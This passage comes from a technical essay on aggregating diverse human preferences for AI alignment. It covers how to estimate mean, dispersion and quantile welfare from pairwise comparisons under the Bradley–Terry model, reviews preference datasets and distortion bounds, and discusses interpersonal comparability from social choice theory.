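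C/k + C′·3^k × (the difference between their moments),

where C and C′ are constants. At k = 200, 3^k is about 10⁹⁵.

Much of this magnification comes from using powers of utility. With two features, the utility of the option (1, 0) is cos t, and the planner can estimate the average of cos jt instead of the average of cosʲt. The noise then grows only in proportion to j. With d features it grows roughly as j^(d/2), so this remedy works only when d is small. When d is larger, a planner who wants a percentile is better off asking each person more questions.

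### More people or more answers each

Suppose there are ten features, types are spread evenly over the sphere, and a planner wants to estimate the mean and the second moment of one option's utilities, each with a typical error of 0.01. The table shows how many people she must ask if she uses every pair of answers from the same person.

| Answers per person | People, mean | Total answers, mean | People, second moment | Total answers, second moment |
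|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,900 | **14,900** | impossible | – |
| 2 | 8,000 | 15,900 | 22,200 | 44,500 |
| 5 | 3,800 | 18,900 | 3,100 | 15,500 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 23,900 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
| 17 | 1,800 | 30,900 | 590 | **10,000** |
| 67 | 1,200 | 80,900 | 230 | 15,600 |

For estimating the mean, a given number of answers is most informative when each comes from a different person, although two answers per person are almost as good. For the second moment, the planner needs pairs of answers from the same person, and a person who gives m answers provides m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Going from two answers per person to 17 cuts the total number of answers needed by more than three-quarters. Beyond 17, differences between people become the main source of error, and only asking more people reduces it.

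Two answers reveal little about any one person, but the planner only needs to know the population. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives an example in which many coins are flipped twice each, and a quarter of them land heads both times and a quarter tails both times. By the same reasoning as for repeated answers to one question, every coin must be fair, including those that landed heads twice.

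With many answers per person, the planner can estimate each person's utility and read the percentile directly from the estimates, without using moments. Noise in the estimates makes the population look more unequal than it is. In the example, the true standard deviation is 0.32, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.89 with two answers per person and 0.35 with 67. With 67 answers per person, the estimate of a low percentile would therefore be only slightly too low.

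### What existing datasets provide

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Comparisons per person | Links a person's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 (average) | no |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 (average) | by network address |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 491,867 | 3.7 (average) | by network address |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | yes |
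| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 (median) | yes |

LM Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena. The January figures come from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, and the August figures come from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), by Chen, Zheng and Zhu. The other three rows come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment at Meta.

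Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness has by far the most answers per person, but the planner can't tell who gave which answers. Publishing only averages also hides how each person answered. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the HelpSteer2 dataset at first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores for each response, and a later update added the individual annotations.

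Participation in the Arena is much less even than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues report that, on pairs of models that stayed unchanged, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, or about 60 to 70 votes each, while everyone else averaged about 2.5. Somebody with 70 votes supplies 2,415 pairs of votes, while somebody with two supplies only one. A planner should therefore give each person equal weight, because counting all pairs equally would mostly measure the spread among the most active voters. Even then, people who voted only once provide no information about the second moment, and they may differ from those who voted again. In the same month and for the same pair of models, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to call both answers bad. Identifying voters by network address adds another error, because people who share a connection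 look like one person with inconsistent tastes.

The public Arena log also leaves out the text of prompts and answers, so the planner cannot compute their features. She can still treat each language model as one option on a fixed list, as Aiyer and Shao do. One of their methods ranks m models whose average utilities differ by at least Δ using on the order of m·log m/Δ² user-task pairs, each with several repeated comparisons.

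PRISM and Community Alignment have enough answers per person for the methods above. If their questions were random directions in ten features and everyone gave the median number of answers, the typical error in the second moment of one option would be about 0.006 for PRISM and 0.0025 for Community Alignment. People in Community Alignment chose among four responses at a time, so each choice gives three pairwise preferences. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts in that dataset.

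Unlike random directions, real questions often leave out values on which people differ. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values, and the choices varied widely within every country. Language models' answers to the same prompts varied much less. When a model wrote four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. If none of the four expresses a value, people's choices among them reveal little about how much they care about it. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

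The source of the responses made a large difference in training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose among responses to PRISM's prompts according to a given value, then fine-tuned language models on its choices. When the responses were PRISM's originals, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. When a single model had written the responses and been told to vary the values in them, the fine-tuned models did better about 70% to 90% of the time.

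## Preferences of unequal strength and noisy answers

Giving every type length 1 makes everyone's preferences equally strong overall. If some people care much more than others about a choice, one comparison per person may not even reveal which option has the higher mean utility.

The usual model of how answers depend on strength is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Let L be a person's utility from option A minus their utility from option B. The person chooses A with probability

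σ(βL) = 1/(1 + e^(−βL)),

where β > 0 sets how sharply answers respond to the gap L. People with no preference choose at random, and people with a strong preference nearly always choose the option they like better. With β = 4, a gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 69% and a gap of 0.8 gives 96%. The second gap is four times as large, but it moves the probability only 2.4 times as far from one half, because a probability can't exceed 1.

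One answer from each of many people reveals the average of σ(βL), while the mean objective needs the average of L. Suppose B gives everyone a utility of 0.8, while A gives 72% of people 1 and the other 28% nothing. With A instead of B, the first group gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.8, so the average gap is

0.72 × 0.2 − 0.28 × 0.8 = −0.08.

With β = 4, the share of answers in favour of A is

0.72 × 0.690 + 0.28 × 0.039 = 0.508.

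A wins the comparison although it has a lower mean and is far more unequal. In another population, everyone could gain 0.008 from A, and the share choosing A would again be 50.8%. A planner who sees one answer per person can't tell these populations apart, however many people she asks, even though B has the higher mean in the first and A has the higher mean in the second.

The problem also arises with curves other than the logistic. Halpern and colleagues note that average utility is not identifiable unless the probability is linear in the gap, which is impossible if gaps can be arbitrarily large. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, for any continuous curve, anonymous answers do not determine the ranking by average utility, even with two options and two types of people. It credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with an earlier version of this result for people who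 answer without noise.

### What a single fitted score measures

Developers commonly fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers, as if they came from the same person. A single model can match the data exactly only if the odds multiply. For instance, if A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A must beat C six to one. Answers from a mixed population generally break this rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting then produces the model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed shares, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

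If each response can have its own score, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking can therefore change with the mix of alternatives, even when nobody's preferences do. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally large groups have these utilities:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
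|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | **5** | 4 |

With β = 1 and responses 1 and 2 equally common in the data, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 above response 2. The researchers also estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often the options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions, including the top option for 136.

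Another example from the paper concerns the length of a summary. A third of people get 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. Another third have the opposite tastes, and the rest get 1 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries each have a mean of 1.33, but the medium one, with a mean of 1, has the highest Borda count. The paper calls this promoting mediocrity. An egalitarian planner might welcome the result, because the medium summary gives everyone exactly 1, and the dispersion-adjusted mean favours it for any α above about 0.18. But she couldn't rely on the fitted scores to protect people who do badly, because the logistic curve compresses large losses as well as large gains, which is how A won in the opening example.

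### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the highest achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the planner has unlimited data. If each person answers once, every method has a distortion of at least

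(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on distortion | 1.08 | 1.31 | 2.07 | 5.00 |

A simple population explains the value for β = 4. Suppose there are many options, and 2.03% of people get 1 from option A and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The few who love A choose it 98% of the time, and the rest choose it 49% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are also even. The planner can't tell which option is A and will probably choose one of the others. A has a mean of 0.0203 and each of the others has a mean of 0.0098, so she gets less than half of the achievable mean. (If she used the dispersion-adjusted mean with α above about 0.08, she would want one of the others anyway.)

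The bound rises with β, so the worst case gets worse as answers become less noisy. When people's answers are partly random, how often they choose one option over another indicates how strongly they prefer it. Without noise, a preference of strength 0.01 produces the same answer as one of strength 1. Gölz and colleagues note that the worst-case loss must then grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for methods that choose at random.

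Ranking by Borda count has a distortion of at least about β for large β, and at most a constant times β². Nash learning from human feedback achieves about β/2, the lowest possible for large β. It looks for a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no alternative beats more than half the time, rather than giving each response a score. The difference grows when training must keep the language model close to its original behaviour. Nash learning keeps its bound of about β/2, while the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of standard training can exceed any limit that depends only on β.

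Collecting more answers per person does not by itself improve these guarantees. The lower bound still applies to both methods because neither uses the links between a person's answers.

### Why the linear model escapes

The earlier positive result for the mean depends on equal strength, but it still holds when answers are noisy. The results of Ge and colleagues for several answers per person extend to noisy answers. The procedure for one answer per person also still works, because the same symmetry as before makes the average recorded direction for a person of type θ a constant times θ. Noise makes the constant smaller, but it remains the same for everybody. With three features, β = 4 and options that differ by a vector of length 1, the constant falls from 0.25 to 0.204, so the planner needs about one and a half times as many people.

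If types have different lengths, the constant also depends on the length. In the same example, someone with weights twice as large contributes only 16% more to the average, when they should contribute 100% more.

The planner can avoid this problem if she can have people compare options that differ very little. For small gaps the logistic curve is nearly straight, with σ(βL) ≈ ½ + βL/4. Suppose A and B are divisible, and people compare B with a blend of 10% A and 90% B. The gaps shrink to 0.02 and −0.08, and the blend wins only 49.2% of comparisons, so B now correctly comes out ahead. Dividing the shortfall from one half by 0.1 gives an estimated gap of −0.078, close to the true −0.08. But the planner would need about 16,000 people for a shortfall this small to be two standard errors from zero. The method also requires answers to become more random as options become more alike, and it can't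 be used on a fixed list of texts that can't be blended.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* offers another solution for a population made up of a few known groups of equal size. The planner asks one member of each group the same question and keeps only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of unanimous A answers to unanimous B answers is e raised to β times the sum of the groups' gaps. With two groups, gaps of 0.2 and −0.8 and β = 4, both members choose A 2.7% of the time and B 29.8% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is −2.4, and dividing it by β and by the number of groups gives the correct average gap of −0.3.

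This discards the two-thirds of cases in which the members disagree, and the discarded share grows with the number of groups. The paper proves that with more than three groups, no method that trains a language model directly on the answers can use those cases and still be guaranteed to find the best model for the mean. In an experiment with three simulated groups that preferred different lengths, training a reward model on unanimous answers raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

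### Repeating the same question

Aiyer and Shao assume neither known groups nor blends. As explained earlier, d repeated answers from each person reveal only the averages of p, p², …, pᵈ, where p is the person's probability of choosing A. The gap is an infinite sum of polynomials in p:

L = (1/β) · [(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …].

The probability that k answers all favour A is pᵏ, so the planner can estimate the kth term from k answers. If she asks an unlimited number of people and stops after d terms, she gets the following estimates of the average gap in the opening example.

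| Answers per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated average gap | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | −0.002 | −0.034 | −0.08 |

The estimate has the right sign from the fourth answer onwards. If gaps lie between −1 and 1, neither p nor 1 − p can exceed σ(β), so the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as σ(β)ᵈ. The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only logarithmically in 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest average gap the planner must detect.

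To prove that no method can do better, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations for every d. The two populations give identical results when each person gives d answers, but A has the higher mean in one and B in the other. The gap between the means is the same size in both populations and is at least 2rᵏ/(βk), where r = tanh(β/4) and k is the smallest odd number above d.

| Answers per person | Undetectable gap, β = 1 | Undetectable gap, β = 4 |
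|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.0098 | 0.074 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.00035 | 0.026 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.000015 | 0.011 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.00000003 | 0.0023 |

The logarithm also depends on how the planner uses the answers. The obvious method, which averages maximum-likelihood estimates of each person's gap restricted to the possible range from −1 to 1, is biased. If someone's true gap is 1, unlucky answers can lower their estimate but lucky ones can't raise it above 1, so on average it is too low by about 1/√d. Someone with a gap of −½ is far from either limit, and their bias is only about 1/d. If slightly more than a third of people have a gap of 1 and the rest have −½, A has a slightly higher mean, but the averaged estimates favour B. Asking more people then makes the planner more likely to wrongly choose B. To bring the bias below Δ, the planner needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

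The randomised method mentioned earlier needs far fewer answers. For each person, the planner draws a random number K, usually small, and asks the question K times. For every k up to K, she records 1/k if the first k answers all favour A, −1/k if they all favour B and 0 otherwise. She divides each entry by the probability that K is at least k, to make up for the people she stopped asking before the kth question, and adds up each person's entries. The average of these totals, divided by β, is the sum above, up to the largest K she allows.

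The researchers compared the methods on five simulated language models with β = 1. The table gives the smallest tested number of repeats at which each method would rank all five models correctly with unlimited people.

| Smallest gap in average utility | Restricted maximum likelihood | Randomised, maximum | Randomised, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.84 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.14 |
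| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.24 |

Using fewer answers makes the estimates noisier. With a gap of 0.015, a limit of 32 repeats and 100,000 sampled user-task pairs, the randomised method found the correct ranking in 91% of simulations. A method that used all 32 answers found it in 99.9%. Restricted maximum likelihood never found it, even with ten million pairs.

A second experiment suggests that such failures may be uncommon in practice. The researchers sorted prompts from LM Arena into 30 clusters and used the votes to estimate how well five language models did in each. With the actual mix of prompts, a single answer was enough for every method except one, which needed 16 because it had a stricter limit on bias. Restricted maximum likelihood failed only when the mix was at least nine-tenths of the way to one designed to make it fail, and then it needed 96 repeats. But grouping votes by prompt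 averages out differences between people who ask similar things. The experiment also used β = 1, which keeps every probability between 27% and 73%, where the logistic curve is nearly straight.

### What the egalitarian objectives cost

Aiyer and Shao consider only the mean. The results below for egalitarian objectives are derived from the same reasoning and are not published theorems. Suppose B gives everybody the same known utility, so that differences in L are differences in how well off people are under A.

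*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* approximates the standard deviation from two answers per person. The two answers give the variance of p across people, and dividing that by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap gives the variance of utility. (The paper also proves that a broad class of methods, including most of those in practical use, can't estimate this variance consistently from anonymous answers.) In the opening example, the approximation is 0.30, while the true standard deviation is 0.45. The formula treats the curve as straight, so it understates the losses of the 28%.

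The error shrinks quickly with more repeats. The square of L is a smooth function of p over the possible range, so polynomials approach it at a geometric rate, as they do L itself. With two answers per person, the planner can determine the average of L² to within 0.02 if β = 1, but only to within 0.19 if β = 4. To get the standard deviation to within ε when it may be close to zero, she needs the variance to within about ε². That only doubles the number of repeats, since log(1/ε²) = 2·log(1/ε). Estimating the average logarithm of utility also takes a logarithmic number of repeats if utilities stay away from zero, though the number rises as utilities get closer to zero.

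A quantile is much harder to estimate. The planner needs the share of people whose gain is below some level v. This share is the average of a step function that equals 1 when p is below σ(βv) and 0 when it is above. Any polynomial differs from this function by at least ½ somewhere near the step. If many people could be close to the step, no fixed number of repeats guarantees even a rough estimate of the share.

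The planner can do better if people are spread out. *Learning Populations of Parameters* shows that with t answers per person and enough people, she can recover the distribution of p to within a Wasserstein distance of order 1/t. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it. The method maximizes the likelihood of the whole distribution, so it avoids the bias from averaging separate estimates for each person. Their guarantee requires t to be below a constant times the logarithm of the number of people, so doubling t can require squaring the number of people.

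The earlier bounds convert this distance into errors in the quantile and the worst-share average. The table gives the number of repeats that guarantees an error of at most ε, omitting constants that depend on β.

| Objective | Repeats per person |
|---|---|
| Mean | log(1/ε) |
| Dispersion-adjusted mean | log(1/ε) |
| Average logarithm, utilities away from zero | log(1/ε) |
| Average of the worst-off share q | 1/(qε) |
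| q-quantile, density near it at least c | 1/(cε²) |
| q-quantile, any distribution | no finite number |

If the density is also bounded above, classical moment inequalities reduce the number of repeats for the quantile to order 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is still on the order of a hundred, while log(1/ε) is less than 5.

All these figures again assume that people answer afresh each time. If everyone remembered their first answer and repeated it, the sign of the estimated average gap would depend only on which option won the first round. In the opening example, A wins the first round, so the estimate would favor A no matter how often she repeated the question.

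## Where each person's utility scale starts

Suppose option y gives each of two people a utility of 2, while option y′ gives the first person 3 and the second person 1. The means are equal, so an egalitarian planner prefers y. Now suppose the second person is 2 better off than the planner thought, whichever option is chosen. Option y then gives 2 and 4 and option y′ gives 3 and 3, so the means are still equal but the planner now prefers y′. The first person still prefers y′ by 1 and the second still prefers y by 1, so neither would answer any comparison differently.

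Asking more questions doesn't reveal where a person's utility scale starts. Repeated comparisons, graded comparisons and choices among three options all depend on the differences between one person's utilities, and adding a constant to all of that person's utilities leaves those differences unchanged. It doesn't affect choices between lotteries either, because it changes the expected utility of each lottery by the same amount.

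Researchers therefore fix the zero by convention. Aiyer and Shao set every user's utility from one reference model to zero, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues make each person's utilities add up to zero across the list of options. These conventions are harmless for ranking options by their mean or predicting choices. For an egalitarian planner, they can decide the outcome:

| Convention | Utilities from y | Utilities from y′ | Egalitarian choice |
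|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0 from y | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | y |
| Everyone gets 0 from y′ | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | y′ |
| Each person's utilities add up to 0 | −½, ½ | ½, −½ | tie |

### What a personal constant changes

Let a be the constant added to a person's utilities, which can differ from person to person. The mean of every option rises by the average of a, so the ranking by means stays the same. The variance of an option with utilities u becomes

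Var(u) + 2·Cov(u, a) + Var(a).

Var(a) is the same for all options, but the covariance varies. It is positive when an option gives more to people with larger constants and negative when it gives them less. In the opening example it is 0 for y and −1 for y′, so the variance of y rises from 0 to 1 and that of y′ falls from 1 to 0. The lowest utility stays at 2 under y and rises from 1 to 3 under y′. The geometric mean rises from 2 to 2.83 under y and from 1.73 to 3 under y′, so the ranking by average logarithm also reverses.

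Moving one person's zero can change the choice for a larger group. In the ten-person table, option D gives one person 10 and everyone else 5. If we subtract 5 from that person's utility for every option, D gives everybody 5. At α = 1, D's dispersion-adjusted mean rises from 4 to 5, A's falls from 5 to 3, and the other three options score less than 3. D therefore wins, although it won under none of the objectives before the change.

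Even constants unrelated to the choice can matter. Suppose they average zero, have a standard deviation of 3 and are uncorrelated with people's utilities from every option. Each variance then rises by 9, so the standard deviation goes from 0 to 3 for A but only from 4 to 5 for B. The spread that an option adds counts for less when people are already unequal for other reasons. At α = 1, A and B now tie at 2, and C has the highest score, 2.9.

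### What each rule must compare between people

In 1970 Amartya Sen began classifying rules for group choice by which comparisons between people they require. The method is to list the changes to people's utility scales that would leave the planner's information the same, then look for rules whose rankings stay the same under all of them.

If each person's zero and unit can change independently, hardly any aggregation rules can be used. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe two versions of this result. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers a planner who knows only how each person ranks the options. Sen showed that also knowing the relative sizes of the gaps between options on each person's own scale doesn't help. In both cases, under mild conditions, the only possible rules are dictatorships, which follow only one person's utility. This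 is because a rule comparing two options uses two numbers per person, and changing that person's zero and unit can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order.

Suppose the planner can compare gains between people, but each person's utility scale can still start anywhere. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) prove that ranking options by mean utility is then the only rule that treats people alike, compares two options by the utilities they give, and favours an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

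The opening example shows how the proof works. Since names don't matter, y′ is as good as an option that gives 1 to the first person and 3 to the second. If we lower the first person's scale by 1 and the second person's by 2, y gives 1 and 0, and this other option gives 0 and 1. These differ only in who gets what, so they must tie, and so must y and y′. Similar steps show that any two options with the same total tie, so a rule that doesn't depend on personal zeros can't be egalitarian.

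If the planner can compare levels but not gains, only the quantile rules are left. d'Aspremont and Gevers also require that unaffected people make no difference, that a gain for one person count when nobody loses, and that the rule not always side with the better-off. The result is leximin, which compares the worst-off people under two options, then the second worst-off if the worst-off tie, and so on.

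The average logarithm requires the zero point of each person's utility scale but not a common unit, which is the reverse of what the mean requires. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by b adds ln b to that person's logarithm for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Doubling the second person's utilities in the original example turns (2, 2) and (3, 1) into (2, 4) and (3, 2). The product of utilities is still a third higher for the first option, but the means no longer tie. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, prove that if utilities are positive and each person's unit can be chosen independently, Nash welfare is the only continuous rule that treats people alike and ranks an option higher whenever someone gains and no one loses.

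| Objective | Adding a different constant for each person | Changing each person's unit separately | Adding the same constant for everyone | What the planner must compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | same ranking | can change it | same ranking | gains and losses |
| Quantile | can change it | can change it | same ranking | levels |
| Dispersion-adjusted mean | can change it | can change it | same ranking | levels, gains and losses |
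| Average logarithm | can change it | same ranking | can change it | proportional changes, measured from a meaningful zero |

The dispersion-adjusted mean works on any scale with a common zero and a common unit, even if both are arbitrary. But Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that a planner with only this information can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If utilities of 8 and 14 are as good as 10 and 10, then so are 9 and 12, and so are 6 and 18. The dispersion-adjusted mean with α = 1/3 gives all four pairs a score of 10. Rawls's doubt about penalizing spread at a fixed rate therefore applies to every rule that uses only levels and gains. Such rules also can't take into account whether the whole society is poor or rich.

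Blackorby and Bossert report that if unaffected people must also make no difference, this information supports only the mean and leximin, apart from ways of breaking ties. Rules between these two need more information. The Atkinson family needs a meaningful zero. Another concave family, the exponential, averages −e^(−γu), where γ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality, and needs a meaningful unit instead. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility multiplies every term by the same factor and preserves the ranking, but adding different constants for different people can change it. According to Nebel (2024), the strongest scale on which welfare could plausibly be measured has a meaningful zero and a common but arbitrary unit. Such a scale would support the Atkinson family but not the exponential one.

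### The zero in the linear model

In the linear model, utility is θ·φ with no constant term, so an option whose features are all zero gives everyone a utility of zero. The origin of the feature space therefore fixes the zero point of each person's utility scale, just as unit length fixes the scale's unit.

The opening example is a linear model with types (1, 0) and (0, 1) and options (2, 2) and (3, 1). Adding (0, 2) to both feature vectors leaves their difference unchanged but raises the second person's utilities by 2. In general, adding a vector c to every option's features adds θ·c to the utilities of a person with type θ. Centring embeddings by subtracting their average is a shift of this kind, so it could change which response an egalitarian objective selects without changing any predicted comparison.

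We could make the constant explicit by adding a feature that equals 1 for every option. We couldn't learn people's weights on it from comparisons, because the options never differ on that feature. If we still scaled the extended weight vector to length 1, we would seem to be able to infer the size of the constant from graded comparisons, but only because this scaling would assign larger constants to people who care less about the other features.

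The identification theorems of Ge and colleagues therefore establish how types are distributed, given that everyone has the same unit. This determines how gains and losses from switching between any two options are distributed. The variance of the gain from switching from φ′ to φ, for instance, is

(φ − φ′)ᵀ(M₂ − M₁M₁ᵀ)(φ − φ′),

which doesn't depend on the origin. To get from gains to levels, the planner must also assume that everybody would be equally well off at the origin.

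The right choice can depend on this assumption, as it does with the two opposed camps e₁ and −e₁. The planner can identify this population from two linked answers per person, and under the model she should then choose option e₂, which gives everybody 0. But if the −e₁ camp starts out 2 better off, e₂ gives the camps 0 and 2, while option e₁ gives both of them 1. She should then choose e₁, even though people's answers are the same.

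### Measuring gains from a baseline

The planner can replace the arbitrary origin with a baseline option φ₀, such as no treatment or a chatbot's refusal to answer. A person's gain is θ·(φ − φ₀), so two linked answers per person are enough to find how gains are distributed. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining uses the status quo as the baseline and maximises the product of the parties' gains over it. d'Aspremont and Gevers note in their 2002 survey that this product provides no way to rank options that leave someone no better off than the status quo.

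Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, instead assume an origin that is one of the worst states for everybody. In the linear model, as explained earlier, one comparison per person is then enough to rank the options that are better than φ₀ for everyone by Nash welfare. If answers have no noise, this is true even when some people care much more strongly than others, because each person's units don't affect the ranking. But no such origin exists for the opposed camps, since whatever one camp gains the other loses.

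In *Bentham or Nash?*, Ng (1981) objects that under Nash welfare, a barely perceptible change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. If one option gives two people gains of 0.01 and 100 and another gives them 0.03 and 50, the products of the gains are 1 and 1.5. Nash welfare therefore selects the second option, which gives the first person 0.02 more and the second person 50 less.

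A more general objection to measuring gains is that it ignores inequality in the baseline. Suppose two patients would have utilities of 2 and 8 without treatment. Treatment P raises them to 6 and 8, and treatment Q raises them to 4 and 10. Both treatments give the same mean, but P leaves the patients more equal. The gains, however, are 4 and 0 under P and 2 and 2 under Q, so an egalitarian objective applied to gains selects Q. Ignoring the baseline may be acceptable for a chatbot, whose developer may want only to share the benefits of its answers fairly. It is harder to defend for a health service that wants to help people who are already badly off.

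Measuring gains from a baseline also favours the baseline option. It gives everyone a gain of zero, so its gains have no spread, and to beat it another option needs an average gain of more than α times the standard deviation of its gains. In the three-feature version of the ten-person table, whichever of the five options serves as the baseline wins at α = 1. Under the worst-off rule, an option loses to the baseline if even one person would be worse off under it.

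Roberts describes another baseline, based on money. The planner picks a benchmark situation, such as good health, and finds the income at which each person would be as well off in that situation as they are now. Someone with chronic pain and an income of £40,000 might consider this as good as £25,000 without pain, so she counts as worse off than a healthy person with £30,000. The planner can learn these amounts from people's comparisons, but only if they include changes in income and health as well as the planner's options. The method also assumes that healthy people with the same income are equally well off, which is false if one of them has much greater needs.

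### Normalising each person's range

Range normalisation fixes both the zero and the unit of each person's utility scale by assigning 0 to their worst available option and 1 to their best. In the linear model, a person's normalised utilities depend only on the direction of their weight vector, because its length cancels. Two noiseless linked answers per person therefore determine the distribution of normalised utilities, even when strengths differ. If the available options fill a ball around the origin, every type of length 1 has the same highest and lowest utility, so the usual conventions are already a form of range normalisation.

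The results can be quite different with a limited menu. The table shows what happens to the ten people when each person's range is normalised.

| Option | Mean | Mean − 1 standard deviation | Mean after adding a sixth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.04 | **0.87** |
| C | **0.57** | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.47 | **0.27** | 0.85 |

Option A originally gave everyone 5, but it now counts as unequal because half of the group have no worse option while the others do. The sixth option gives everyone −10 on the original scale, so nobody would choose it. Adding it still moves B ahead of C, because it stretches people's ranges in different proportions.

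Arrow raised this objection to adding up normalised utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply in their survey that it loses its force if the list of options already includes the worst outcome imaginable for everyone. The planner then has to decide what that outcome is and find out how people compare it with the real ones.

Even a fixed list doesn't make equal ranges fair. Suppose one person's utilities run from 1 to 2 and another's from 8 to 9. After normalisation, the first person counts as perfectly well off at 2 and the second as having nothing at 8. An egalitarian planner using the normalised scores would help the second person first, even though the first is worse off, because normalisation removes the differences in level that she wanted to reduce.

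*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) divides each person's utility by their ability, defined as the most they could obtain if they could dictate the choice. If a utility of 0 already means the same for everyone, this changes only personal units, so it does not change how Nash welfare ranks the options. Under the worst-off rule, however, somebody who gets 2 out of a possible 2 then counts as better off than somebody who gets 5 out of a possible 10. This is reasonable only if people are responsible for how much they could achieve.

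### Asking for ratings

Ratings could provide the missing levels directly. If everyone used the rating scale the same way, one accurate rating of an option from each person would show how that option's utilities are distributed across people, which is enough for every objective.

People use rating scales differently. If the second person in the opening example rates everything 2 points too high, the planner sees (2, 4) and (3, 3) when the true utilities are (2, 2) and (3, 1). She can't tell from comparisons whether the extra 2 reflects welfare or a rating habit. Ge and colleagues note that reporting amounts of utility is mentally demanding, but they cite research showing that even a few bits of such information can improve group choices.

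The wording of the question matters too. A person in great difficulty may give a chatbot's answer the same 4 out of 5 as a person whose life is going well, because both are rating the answer. To learn about utility levels, the planner has to ask how well off people would be with each option.

A planner can correct for rating habits by having everyone rate the same few descriptions of other people's lives, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. If one person rates every description 2 points higher than another does, the planner can subtract 2 from that person's rating of their own life. This assumes that both people picture the described lives the same way and that each rates their own life by the same standard they apply to the descriptions.

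### When rough comparisons are enough

The planner may not need exact zeros. Roberts describes Sen's idea of partial comparability, under which the planner ranks two options only if all the scales she considers plausible agree on the ranking. In Sen's example, we can easily accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost.

Suppose the unknown personal constants have a standard deviation of at most s. They can then change the standard deviation of any option by at most s, so under the dispersion-adjusted mean, one option's lead over another is safe if it is larger than 2αs. In the ten-person table at α = 1, A leads C by 0.4, so the lead is safe if s is below 0.2. This is a small margin on a scale where utilities run from 1 to 11. For example, C overtakes A if the person who gets 1 under C is 0.7 better off under every option than the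 planner thought.
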